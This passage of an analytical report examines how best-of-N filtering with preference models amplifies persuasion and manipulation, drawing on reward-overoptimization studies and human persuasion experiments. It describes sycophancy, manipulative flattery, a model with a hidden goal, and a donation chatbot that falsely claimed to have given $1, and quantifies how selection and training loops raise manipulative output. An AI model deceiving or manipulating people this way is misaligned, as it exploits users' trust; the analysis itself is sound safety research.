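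If r = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the top-scoring draft of sixteen is expected to beat the average draft by 0.53s. The expected lead rises to 0.97s with a thousand drafts and 1.46s with a million. A perfect selector would need only four drafts to do better than this selector does with a thousand, and nine to do better than it does with a million. In the leaflet example, selecting from a thousand drafts would raise the share of readers won over from 5% to about 6%.

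Improving the selector therefore increases the gain far more than adding drafts does. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the gain at any N, while a city that kept the weaker selector would need nearly 3,000 drafts to double the gain it got from sixteen. This also applies to anyone who wants to use a filter to manipulate people, because being able to generate text easily doesn't help them predict what will work.

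Developers usually report a selector's accuracy as the share of pairs that it ranks correctly. If everything is normally distributed, r = 0.3 corresponds to about 60% of pairs, and 75% of pairs corresponds to r = 0.71. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the prompts and outputs in use differ from those in the benchmark. Filtering also uses only the top of the ranking, so a selector could rank ordinary leaflets well and still be useless at telling the best ones apart. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidates, half of all winners come from roughly the top 1% of the model's outputs.

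The amount of training data also limits a preference model. In a simplified setting, Aouad and colleagues prove that a selector trained on M comparisons can't gain more than s√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however many candidates it chooses from. Here p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, which stands in for how well the comparisons carry over to new prompts. With 2,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the cap is about 2.7s, the same gain a perfect selector gets from 200 candidates. With 300,000 comparisons, the cap rises only to 4.2s.

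To test the idea, they used a large preference model in place of people and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. The smaller models then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest quality they reached grew almost exactly as √(ln M), although plain ln M fitted nearly as well in several tests. Aouad and colleagues compare the process to picking from normally distributed draws with a noisy judge, which suggests that the simple formulas above are a reasonable starting point, at least for general answer quality, though the tests didn't measure persuasion.

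### Heavy tails

Adding candidates helps much more if a few drafts are far more persuasive than the rest. Suppose persuasiveness follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, so that the share of drafts above any level x is (m/x)², where m is the lowest possible value. The best of N drafts will typically be near the level where that share is 1/N, which is x = m√N. A hundred times more candidates therefore make the best one about ten times as persuasive. With a normal distribution, going from a hundred drafts to ten thousand would increase the best draft's lead over the average by only about half.

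In this Pareto case, an average draft scores 2m. The best of sixteen is on average 3.6 times as persuasive as that, the best of a thousand 28 times, and the best of a million almost 900 times. The standard deviation s is infinite, so formulas that use it no longer work. A few exceptionally high-scoring drafts account for much of these averages. Half the time, the best of sixteen is less than two and a half times as persuasive as an average draft.

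Persuasion can't follow such a curve for long if its measure has a maximum, such as 100% certainty or the town's whole population. Yano and colleagues list bounded distributions as a separate family, in which the best draft approaches a ceiling as N grows. The evolutionary argument for natural defences against manipulation also points to a ceiling, but doesn't establish where it is. Outcomes such as how much money a reader hands over, or how many people pass a leaflet on, can take more extreme values. The city could hardly tell from sixteen drafts, or even a hundred, which kind of tail it is dealing with.

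A heavy tail also makes a poor selector more dangerous. At r = 0.3, the errors in the official's scores have about 3.2 times the spread of persuasiveness, enough to hide ordinary differences between leaflets. But the largest of sixteen such errors averages only about 5.6s, so a draft 20s more persuasive than the rest would almost certainly still score highest. If overpowering leaflets exist, a selector who is barely better than chance on ordinary pairs could still find one among her drafts.

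### When higher scores stop meaning better drafts

Drawing more candidates can also hurt, although it helped the selector to some extent in every case so far. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2022, using a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and training smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. As a small model chose among more and more candidates, quality according to the large model rose at first and then fell. Quality followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depended on the selector. The researchers chose this formula using up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

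By this formula, quality falls slowly after the peak, and the whole gain has disappeared when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If quality peaked at a hundred candidates, it would fall back to that of an unfiltered answer at about five million, assuming the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed error can't produce a fall, so there must have been some other kind of error. The generators and selectors were GPT-3 models, which are now very old, and no people judged the answers.

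One possible cause is an error with a heavy tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a draft's score as its true quality plus an independent error, and consider the drafts that score above some bar. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of the drafts that pass eventually returns to the average of all drafts as the bar rises, because very high scores then usually come from large errors. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the drafts that pass keeps rising with the bar.

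The preference models that Kwa and colleagues tested, which had 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, seemed to have light tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chatbot looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of tokens that this model would overrate. The best one scored only moderately well, and the chatbot had about a one in 10^582 chance of writing it, so it would never have appeared among the candidates. These results are mildly reassuring, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and this matters more for manipulation than the shape of the tail.

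Gui and colleagues work out how the shape of the error distribution affects best-of-N when quality is bounded and the error is independent of quality.

- With normal errors, quality keeps improving as N grows.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to that of a random draft.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) described a rise followed by a fall as a common trend, but Gui and colleagues found few clear cases in 70 combinations of task and selector, with up to 32 answers per prompt. Those cases were all in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with up to 256 answers, no selector that saw both question and answer had a clear downturn. One selector that saw only the answers did best with four candidates and had lost about six percentage points of accuracy by 256. A program can check the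 answers to all these tasks. Approval of a bridge plan has no such check, so the results may not carry over to it.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a worst-case guarantee that makes no assumption about tails. It splits the possible loss, compared with a better model, into two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as ε√N, where ε² is the selector's average squared error on unfiltered outputs. This growth follows from the N-fold limit, since filtering can make the outputs with the worst errors up to N times as common and so raise the average squared error to as much as Nε². On a quality scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.1, the second part is 0.4 for 16 candidates and 1, the whole scale, for 100. The paper constructs cases that come close to this growth. It also reports that performance rose and then fell as N increased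 on a set of school mathematics problems, and cautions that it may be impossible to know in advance where the fall begins for a particular prompt.

### More manipulation or only more waste

Quality can drop without any manipulation, since the winning draft might just be dull or contain a mistake that the selector missed. Drawing more candidates makes the winner more likely to be manipulative only if manipulative and honest drafts have different score distributions. The table extends the earlier examples, in which 20% of drafts are manipulative, to larger numbers of candidates. It shows the share of winners that are manipulative under three assumptions about how manipulative drafts' scores compare with honest drafts' scores. Both sets of scores are normally distributed, and the comparisons are in units of the honest drafts' standard deviation.

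| Candidates | 0.3 higher on average, same spread | 0.3 lower, same spread | 0.3 lower, spread 50% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| 16 | 29% | 13% | 29% |
| 100 | 34% | 10% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 8% | 82% |

A steady preference for manipulative drafts raises their share surprisingly slowly, and even a million candidates would bring it only to about half. A difference in spread has a much larger effect. In the last column, a selector that favours honesty in most pairs still delivers a manipulative draft four times out of five when it chooses from a thousand candidates.

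Yano and colleagues analyse the same contest between correct and incorrect answers and estimate that the wider-spread group catches up at about N = exp(g²/(2h²)) candidates, where g is the gap between the averages and h is the difference between the spreads. For the last column, N is barely above one. If manipulative drafts scored one standard deviation lower on average and had a spread only 25% larger, N would be about 3,000, and a filter with sixteen candidates would look entirely safe. The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it ignores how rare manipulative drafts are, and rarer drafts take more candidates to catch up.

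The spread may be wider because a preference model may give clumsy flattery a low score but score a deft compliment above anything in an honest draft. This is a guess, but developers could check it by comparing the scores of flattering and honest drafts. Checking overall accuracy wouldn't be enough. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, a selector with a rank accuracy of 83% still showed a clear downturn because its errors were largest on the worst candidates.

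Errors unrelated to manipulation have the opposite effect. If they are heavy-tailed and equally common in both groups, the winner of a very large draw is close to a random draft, and the manipulative share goes back to 20%. The city would then have paid for thousands of drafts and received one no better, and no more manipulative, than the first.

A small test may not show which of these situations applies. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw in the top fraction δ of scores is nearly undetectable until the number of candidates N is about 1/δ. If a preference model misjudges only the 0.1% of drafts it scores highest, the problem will hardly show with sixteen candidates but will affect most winners with a thousand. Sharma and colleagues found that choosing among up to 32 replies hardly changed the share of disempowering ones, but this is weak evidence about what would happen with the same preference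 model and ten thousand replies. Their earlier study provides better evidence that large draws needn't go wrong, since choosing among 4,096 replies still reduced sycophancy on average, though that result comes from one old selector.

### When none of the drafts is good

Best-of-N always returns a draft, even when every draft is bad. Suppose the bridge has no affordable solution, and each plan has a 3% chance of looking good enough for the official to sign. The chance that at least one looks good enough is 39% with sixteen plans and 95% with a hundred. Her risk of signing a bad plan rises only because there are more plans, since their quality and her judgement stay the same.

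Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this a false acceptance and argue that it becomes more common as N grows on hard prompts, where good answers are very rare. The risk can fall again once N is large enough that the pool usually contains a good answer. If one plan in fifty were good and always outscored the bad ones, the official's risk of signing a bad plan would peak at about a third with thirty drafts, which are enough to find a convincing plan but often too few to find a good one. With a hundred drafts, the risk would fall to 13%.

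Rho and Lee's experiment used a very small model, with 270 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier stood in for human judges, and a trained selector chose the best continuation and decided whether it was acceptable. Over 1,000 prompts, the number of unacceptable continuations that the selector accepted rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. Average quality also improved, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because Rho and Lee also report that 88% of the answers accepted at 32 candidates were acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with 210 false acceptances on 1,000 prompts. The direction of the effect is easier to trust, since it follows from the argument about hard prompts and doesn't depend on film reviews.

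## What selecting for persuasiveness has done in experiments with people

How much a filter adds to persuasion depends on how widely a model's drafts vary in persuasiveness and how well the selector can identify the stronger ones. Only experiments with people can measure either factor. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured their combined effect. They had 19 language models argue with UK adults about politics, and in some of the conversations a filter chose the model's replies.

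### A selector trained on changes of mind

The three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and recorded 76,977 participations by 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Each participant rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of 707 political stances, chatted with a model and then rated the stance again. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant of the stance using one of eight rhetorical strategies, chosen at random. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

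The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 9 points means, for example, that average agreement ended at 59 instead of 50, not that 9% of people changed sides.

The researchers built the selector by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o to predict belief change from the conversation so far, using 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant had moved. At every turn, the model doing the arguing wrote 12 candidate replies in the second study, or 20 in the third, and the participant received the one with the highest predicted belief change. The arguing model's weights stayed fixed, so this was best-of-N with a frozen model, repeated for each reply, although the paper lists it under "post-training".

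The selector was trained on how far each reply moved people's views, regardless of whether they liked it. If a reply annoyed someone but moved them ten points, the selector learned to favour replies like it. The results therefore show what a filter does for somebody who sets out to persuade and has the data to do it, but not whether a selector trained on approval would have picked the same replies.

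Such data are also much harder to collect than approval ratings, and a thumbs-up button doesn't provide them. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take more than 8,000 hours of people's time, and every participant has to state their view before and after.

### What the filter added

| Models writing the replies | Candidates per reply | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | +2.32 points |
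| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 12 | −0.08 points |
| GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | 20 | +0.80 points |

Anyone can download the weights of the two Llama models. Without the filter, the models moved people by 7.3 points on average, so the filter made them about a third more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the filter raised the smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

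The other models were commercial systems, most of them among the most capable of their time. Across both studies, the filter added an average of 0.63 points to their baseline of 9.8. The second study found no gain, but its reported p-value implies a 95% range from about −1.0 to +0.8, so the two studies could well be measuring the same small effect. The larger number of candidates in the third study explains little, because going from 12 normally distributed candidates to 20 raises the best one's expected lead over the average by only about 15%.

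The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which changed the models' weights. This added only 0.26 points, which could be chance, so selection worked where this kind of training didn't. But telling a model to argue with facts and evidence did about as well as the filter. It made the model 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, and it takes one draft per reply instead of twelve.

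### Why the frontier models gained less

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that selection helped less with the commercial models because their replies were more consistent. If the persuasiveness of replies is normally distributed, the gain from selection is proportional to r × s, where r is the correlation between the selector's scores and real persuasiveness, and s is the spread in persuasiveness among the replies. The results imply that r × s is about 1.4 points for Llama and about 0.4 points for the commercial models in the third study. If the selector was equally accurate for both, the commercial models' replies varied less than a third as much in persuasiveness as Llama's.

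The researchers' explanation looks like the best one. It seems less likely that the selector was worse at ranking those replies, since it was itself a version of GPT-4o and had learned from conversations with GPT-4o, so Llama's writing should have been less familiar to it. Nor was the problem that people could not be persuaded further, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points without a filter, well above the commercial models' average baseline. The researchers' explanation is mildly good news for defenders of filtering, because a filter has less to work with if developers' training makes replies more uniform.

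The researchers still regard their result as a lower bound. All the candidates for a given reply came from the same prompt and used the same rhetorical strategy, so the selector could not, for example, choose statistics over a personal story. A selector choosing among replies written under all eight strategies would have more variation to choose from.

This is right about the filter, but it matters less to somebody who already knows which strategy works best. If the city tells the planner model to write a leaflet full of facts, it already has most of the benefit of choosing between strategies. That leaves only the variation within that one strategy, which is roughly what the experiment measured.

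The same data give some idea of what choosing across all the settings could achieve. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, prompt, personal information and filtering would be most persuasive. The 500 conversations with the highest predictions moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for an average conversation. Among people who began by disagreeing, the effect was 26.1 points.

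### An illustration with a thousand candidates

Nobody has run this experiment with a thousand candidates per reply, but we can make a rough guess by assuming that the drafts' persuasiveness is normally distributed. On average, the best of 12 drafts would then be 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 would be 3.24 above it. Scaling the 2.32-point gain from selection by the ratio of those two numbers gives about 4.6 points. The Llama models' total effect would rise from 9.6 points to about 11.9, close to the newer GPT-4o's effect with a single draft per reply. For the commercial models in the third study, the same calculation raises the gain from 0.80 points to about 1.4.

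This is an illustration, not a forecast. It treats the whole gain as one draw from a normal distribution, although the filter chose every reply in a conversation of about seven turns. This simplification may not matter much, because if each choice adds separately to the gain, every contribution grows by the same ratio, and so does the total.

The other assumptions are less certain. The persuasiveness of replies must stay normally distributed far beyond the range that twelve candidates explore, and a heavier tail would make 4.6 too low. People must still have room to move on a scale that stops at 100. The selector must also be as accurate among the most extreme replies as among ordinary ones, which is doubtful because the top replies out of a thousand would look less like the conversations it learned from, and selectors in other experiments have been least accurate at that extreme. If its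 accuracy broke down there, the gain could be well below 4.6 points or could even shrink as candidates were added.

The calculation also does not separate r from s. A perfect selector would have gained 3.9 points from the same twelve candidates if r was 0.6, and 7.7 points if r was 0.3. In the second case, the candidates included text much more persuasive than what was selected, and a better selector could find it without generating more candidates.

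### What the selector favoured

With the filter on, the Llama models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues consider such claims a key driver of persuasion throughout their experiments. They found that strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim.

At that rate, however, 1.15 extra claims would add only 0.35 points, or 15% of what the filter added. The commercial models in the third study made 0.32 more claims, which by the same calculation accounts for about an eighth of their gain. Unless a claim persuades far more when the strategy stays the same, the selector was mostly selecting for something else, which might have been better chosen claims, a friendlier tone, or the way a reply responded to what the participant had just said. The published figures don't show which, so it is hard to say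 how much of the extra persuasion was rational and how much manipulative.

With the filter, the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. A language model with web search judged the accuracy of each claim, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. Across all the experiments, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, which is about 0.9 false claims per conversation. Adding the filter's changes to these averages would raise that to about 1.2, or one more false claim in every three conversations.

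The falsehoods don't seem to have made the replies more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information in a separate test, it made more inaccurate claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. So the errors were probably a side effect of the selector favouring certain kinds of reply.

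A selector that scores only belief change does not reject claims for being false. That is better than selecting for lies, but residents could still vote for the toll because of a wrong traffic figure. The 500 most persuasive conversations averaged 22.5 claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

### Selecting people instead of replies

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders on ten UK policy stances, using much the same 0–100 scale. The paper doesn't mention choosing among several AI replies, so the results presumably show how persuasive these models are without a filter.

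| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | A tournament and 4 days' notice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two more 4-hour sessions, practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

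The second row shows the effect of selecting people instead of drafts. Before the main study, 1,154 laypeople competed over four rounds to persuade strangers, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to continue. The 87 who continued were 2.5 points more persuasive than laypeople picked at random.

Selection can't explain all of the chosen laypeople's advantage, because they also earned twice the hourly pay, competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and had already had about 13 practice conversations. If none of that had helped and the tournament had ranked everyone perfectly, entrants' skill would need a standard deviation of about 1.4 points to explain the advantage, since the top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

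The ranking can't have been perfect, though. Suppose a participant's final rating varies by 15 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Thirteen conversations would then measure a persuader's skill only to within about 4 points, and luck would have decided many of the places in the ranking. Either laypeople's skill varies by more than this, or better pay and practice explain much of the result.

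Selection among people didn't come close to matching the AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of their human persuaders, apart from the canvassers, and the highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI's average. From the spread within each group, they calculated that a new person drawn at random would have less than a 0.1% chance of beating the AI. The chance was highest for the selected laypeople, at 0.09%. If that estimate is right, the researchers would need to recruit about 770 more people of that standard for an even chance of including one who could beat the AI, and would then have to identify that person. The estimate comes from the far tail of a fitted normal distribution, so it could easily be wrong by a large factor, but the conclusion that such people are rare seems safe.

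The AI's own result may matter more to the dispute about filtering than the tournament does. Defenders say that a filter can only surface what the model already produces, and these models' typical output was already more persuasive than experts' text, without anyone searching for it. We therefore can't rely on persuasion of this strength being rare.

The effect was large but not overpowering. Among participants who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is weak evidence that people reconsidered on reflection, since they forget good arguments as well as bad ones. Any vote or signature they gave in the first week would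 still count after the effect faded.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It sent an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect dropped by 4.2 points, leaving it level with the coached debaters. A leaflet has a fixed length, so the city should probably expect a smaller advantage there than in a chat.

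Whether persuading people with many claims counts as manipulation depends on why it works. Each claim might add a reason, in which case the persuasion is at least partly rational. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, in which case the persuasion exploits a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. They did find that participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

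### Choosing advertisements by experiment

Political campaigns were selecting for persuasiveness before language models could write their advertisements. A campaign makes several advertisements, shows each to a random group of people, compares their views with those of a control group, and broadcasts the most persuasive one. This is best-of-N selection in which the campaign measures each advertisement's effect on real viewers instead of predicting it. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied the practice in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, using a large archive of campaigns' own experiments.

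Measuring persuasiveness introduces its own errors. In a made-up example, a city tests versions of a leaflet about a toll. The versions' true effects have a standard deviation of one point, but residents' ratings vary by 15 points for unrelated reasons. The city can afford 6,000 test readers in all.

| Versions tested | Readers per version | Expected gain from using the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 500 | 1.35 points |
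| 30 | 200 | 1.40 points |
| 120 | 50 | 1.10 points |
| 600 | 10 | 0.64 points |

Adding versions beyond about thirty makes the outcome worse, because each version gets too few readers and the winner is increasingly decided by luck. With twelve versions, the winner's real lead over the average would be 1.35 points. That is more than triple the gain of about 0.4 points from having an official choose among the twelve, if the official could pick the better of two leaflets only 58% of the time. The city should expect a smaller gain than the test suggests, however, because the test would show the winner leading by nearly 2 points.

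A trained selector like the one in the 2025 experiments avoids this limit. Training it requires thousands of test readers, but it can then score any number of new drafts for only the cost of computing. A language model could therefore expand message testing from a dozen versions to thousands, provided that the selector's predictions remain accurate for text unlike any it was trained on.

A campaign's influence also depends on how many people see its message. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that this number tends to vary far more than how persuasive the message is. A leaflet that is a fifth more persuasive has less effect than an ordinary one that reaches twice as many homes.

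### A donation chatbot that filtered its replies

An earlier and much smaller experiment selected replies for something closer to approval than persuasiveness. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, built a chatbot that asked people to donate part of their pay for the task, up to $2, to the charity Save the Children. At each turn the model wrote ten candidate replies. One program removed those that repeated or contradicted earlier parts of the conversation, and a selector chose from the rest. The selector's training data came from a single expert, who spent three hours marking which of the model's candidates were acceptable.

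Fifty people talked to each version.

| Version | Average donation | Share who donated |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, one reply per turn | $0.33 | 50% |
| Repetition and contradiction removed | $0.38 | 57% |
| The same, plus the selector | $0.62 | 72% |
| The same, plus further training of the model | $0.53 | 61% |

Filtering with the selector nearly doubled the average donation without changing the model's weights. Each version was tested with only fifty people, so the true effect could be far smaller. The 95% interval for the increase in the share of people who donated is about 3 to 41 percentage points.

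The selection was also surprisingly mild, since the selector approved about 60% of the candidates. If the chatbot picked at random among those, filtering made no reply more than about 1.7 times as likely at any one turn. The original model was a descendant of GPT-2 that often repeated itself, and users rated the filtered version as much less repetitive. Much of the benefit probably came from removing replies that anyone would have disliked, which a current model rarely produces.

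Shi and colleagues also trained the model using the selector's choices as a reward. The model learned to repeat the same stock sentences, because the selector tended to pick common ones. Filtering with the same flawed selector did not cause this repetition, because the model kept producing varied candidates regardless of which ones the selector picked.

The system did not check whether replies were true. In one conversation with the version that removed only repetition and contradiction, a user asked the chatbot whether it had donated. It replied that it had given $1, and the user decided to give $1 too.

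## Repeated selection, feedback into the prompt, and training on the winners

The donation chatbot and Hackenburg and colleagues' political chatbots both filtered every reply, so a seven-turn conversation involved seven selections. The N-fold limit applies to only one selection. Successive selections raise the limit, and feeding the winning text back into the prompt raises it further. Once a developer trains the model on the winning outputs, the limit no longer applies to the original base distribution.

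### Selecting at every turn

At each turn of a filtered conversation, no reply can become more than N times as likely as it was, given everything said so far. The filter doesn't alter how the user responds to a given conversation, so those probabilities stay the same. Multiplying over T turns gives

probability of a whole conversation with filtering ≤ N^T × its probability without filtering.

With 12 candidates and seven turns, N^T is about 36 million. If the system generated twelve complete conversations and kept the best one, the limit would be only 12, although both methods take 84 replies. (The second method needs a simulated user, because a real one can't have the same conversation twelve times.)

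Actual conversations may fall far short of this ceiling. Suppose a scheme works only if all seven replies flatter the user. The table assumes that each candidate has the same chance of being flattering at every turn, and that the selector picks a flattering reply whenever the twelve include one.

| Share of replies that flatter | Seven in a row, unfiltered | Seven in a row, filtered | Amplification factor |
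|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 128 | 99.8% | 128 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 million | 9.8% | about 980,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 4 million | about 24 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10^21 | 1 in 29 trillion | about 34 million |

The factor approaches 36 million only when flattering replies are so rare that seven in a row remain practically impossible. The second row is more worrying because a conversation that testers would almost never see in an unfiltered model occurs about one time in ten with filtering. That 10% is slightly above the 8.8% of replies that contained a manipulative cue when Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal.

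That row, however, assumes a selector who always picks a flattering draft when there is one. The official who mildly liked compliments raised the share of flattering replies from 20% to 29% by choosing from sixteen drafts. If she chose seven replies in the same way, the share of conversations in which all seven were flattering would rise from about 1 in 78,000 to 1 in 5,800. That is a factor of 13, while the maximum for sixteen candidates and seven turns is 268 million.

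The N^T ceiling is also irrelevant to manipulation that needs only one reply, such as a single false promise. If one reply in a thousand contains a false promise, an unfiltered seven-turn conversation has a 0.7% chance of including at least one. Filtering with twelve candidates per turn can raise that to at most 8.1%, an increase of less than a factor of 12. The ceiling matters for manipulation that has to build up over several turns, such as winning someone's trust before asking for money.

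Choosing every reply raises average persuasiveness more than choosing among finished conversations does, but by much less than the figure of 36 million suggests. Suppose each reply adds its own independent amount to the total effect, and these amounts are normally distributed with equal spread. Choosing the best of twelve replies at all seven turns then gives about 2.6 times the gain of choosing the best of twelve finished conversations. Matching that gain would require choosing from about 70,000 finished conversations. In practice the amounts probably overlap, since a user who has already accepted a point can't be won over to it again. Hackenburg and colleagues' filter, which had the 36-million-fold ceiling in their second study, made the Llama models about a third more persuasive.

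### Selecting across many decisions

Repetition also matters when the decisions are unrelated. Suppose a company supplies the planner model to thousands of cities, which together make a million decisions with it, and one draft in a million is manipulative. Without a filter, we would expect one manipulative approval. If every official chooses from 100 drafts and always picks a manipulative one if there is one, we would expect about 100.

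Each decision still has its own N-fold limit, and the risk to any one official is at most one in 10,000. Whether 100 bad approvals matter depends on what was approved. A hundred overpriced bus depots among a million decisions would be hard to distinguish from ordinary municipal error, but a hundred expected failures would be far too many if a single one could do irreversible damage, such as giving a fraudster control of a city's payments.

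The figure of 100 also assumes that manipulative drafts are spread evenly over the prompts. If they made up a tenth of the drafts on ten prompts and never appeared on the rest, we would still expect one manipulative approval without a filter, but at most ten with it, because only those ten prompts could produce one. Filtering increases manipulative approvals most when manipulative drafts are rare on every prompt, which is also when a test is least likely to find any.

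If the cities replaced their officials with one preference model, its mistakes would probably resemble one another. Most of the manipulative outputs it approved might use the same trick, because the model would overrate that trick each time. Once somebody noticed one, the others would be easier to find.

### Putting the winners back into the prompt

So far, the model has started afresh with every decision. But the official might paste last month's approved plan into the prompt and ask for sixteen more like it. This changes the base distribution, which depends on the prompt, even though the weights remain frozen. In a conversation this happens automatically, since each winning reply becomes part of the text that the model continues.

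Researchers have used such loops to solve problems in mathematics and computing. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, December 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a pretrained language model with a program that scores its output. The model writes short computer programs, the scorer tests them, and the results feed into the next round. Romera-Paredes described the language model to Scientific American as "a creativity engine". Many of its programs are useless and some don't run, but the scorer can discard those quickly.

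Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented *AlphaEvolve*, a successor built on a similar loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution, and gives some of the better ones to a language model to alter. An evaluator then scores the new candidates. Google DeepMind (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

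Those results may partly reflect the large number of programs the system tried, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback. A smaller experiment in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) isolates that effect better. It tested methods for writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Every method used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same budget of 64 drafts per run. One method only prompted the model repeatedly. The evolutionary version that started from scratch drew 16 programs, then ran twelve rounds in which the model wrote four new drafts by modifying earlier programs. Prompting alone gained little after the first few drafts, while the evolutionary searches were still improving when the budget ran out.

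The imaginary leaflet that has to suit its reader in twenty separate respects shows why feedback can help so much. Suppose the official puts the best of her sixteen drafts, which gets about fourteen respects right, into the prompt and asks for sixteen variants. Each variant redoes one randomly chosen respect and gets it right half the time. She keeps the best leaflet so far and repeats the process. On average, she gets a perfect leaflet after about ten rounds and has read roughly 170 drafts, whereas without feedback she would need about a million.

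This also weakens the argument that selection provides too little information to build anything intricate. Ten rounds provide 40 bits instead of 4, and the prompt carries the gains from one round to the next. The N-fold limit still holds within each round, relative to the base distribution that the new prompt creates. Over ten rounds the limits multiply, as they do over the turns of a conversation.

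This example generously assumes that the official can always tell when a leaflet has improved in one respect out of twenty. None of these experiments tried to persuade anyone, and a program that runs on a test problem gets a quick and exact score, while an official's opinion of a leaflet is much noisier. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), several automated methods searched for the best way to set up AI agents, and noisy evaluation led all of them to pick designs that did worse than a simple majority vote. The paper also found that, on mathematical bounds, simple and complex search methods did about equally well if they searched the same space of solutions, so the complexity of the method may matter less than what it can vary.

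A preference model could score leaflets consistently and cheaply, but the loop would then also select for that model's errors. The loop would reach far higher scores than sixteen independent drafts would, and selectors tend to be least reliable at such high scores. The result might be an exceptionally persuasive leaflet or a very strange one that only the preference model rates highly.

These experiments therefore suggest, but don't demonstrate, that feedback could plausibly produce persuasive text that a frozen model would practically never write in one attempt. Hackenburg and colleagues' filter partly tested this on people, because each winning reply shaped the prompt for the next. But it carried nothing over from one participant's conversation to another's, so the system never built on what had worked with earlier participants.

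### Training on the winners

Training removes the need to keep the winners in the prompt. In the ideal case, a model that learned to reproduce its own best-of-16 winners would write single drafts that the selector rates as highly as the best of sixteen from the original model. If the official then chose from sixteen of those drafts and the developer trained the model again, each new draft would match the best of 256 from the original, and after five rounds in total, the best of about a million.

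After those five rounds, a kind of manipulation that the original model produces once in a million drafts, and that the selector ranks above everything else, would appear in 65% of unfiltered drafts, though no one would have read more than sixteen drafts at a time. Actual training is less exact because it uses a limited sample of winners, which would probably contain no such draft in the first round. But a model trained on mild flattery may generalise to stronger flattery that was not in the sample, so training could also increase manipulation faster than this calculation suggests.

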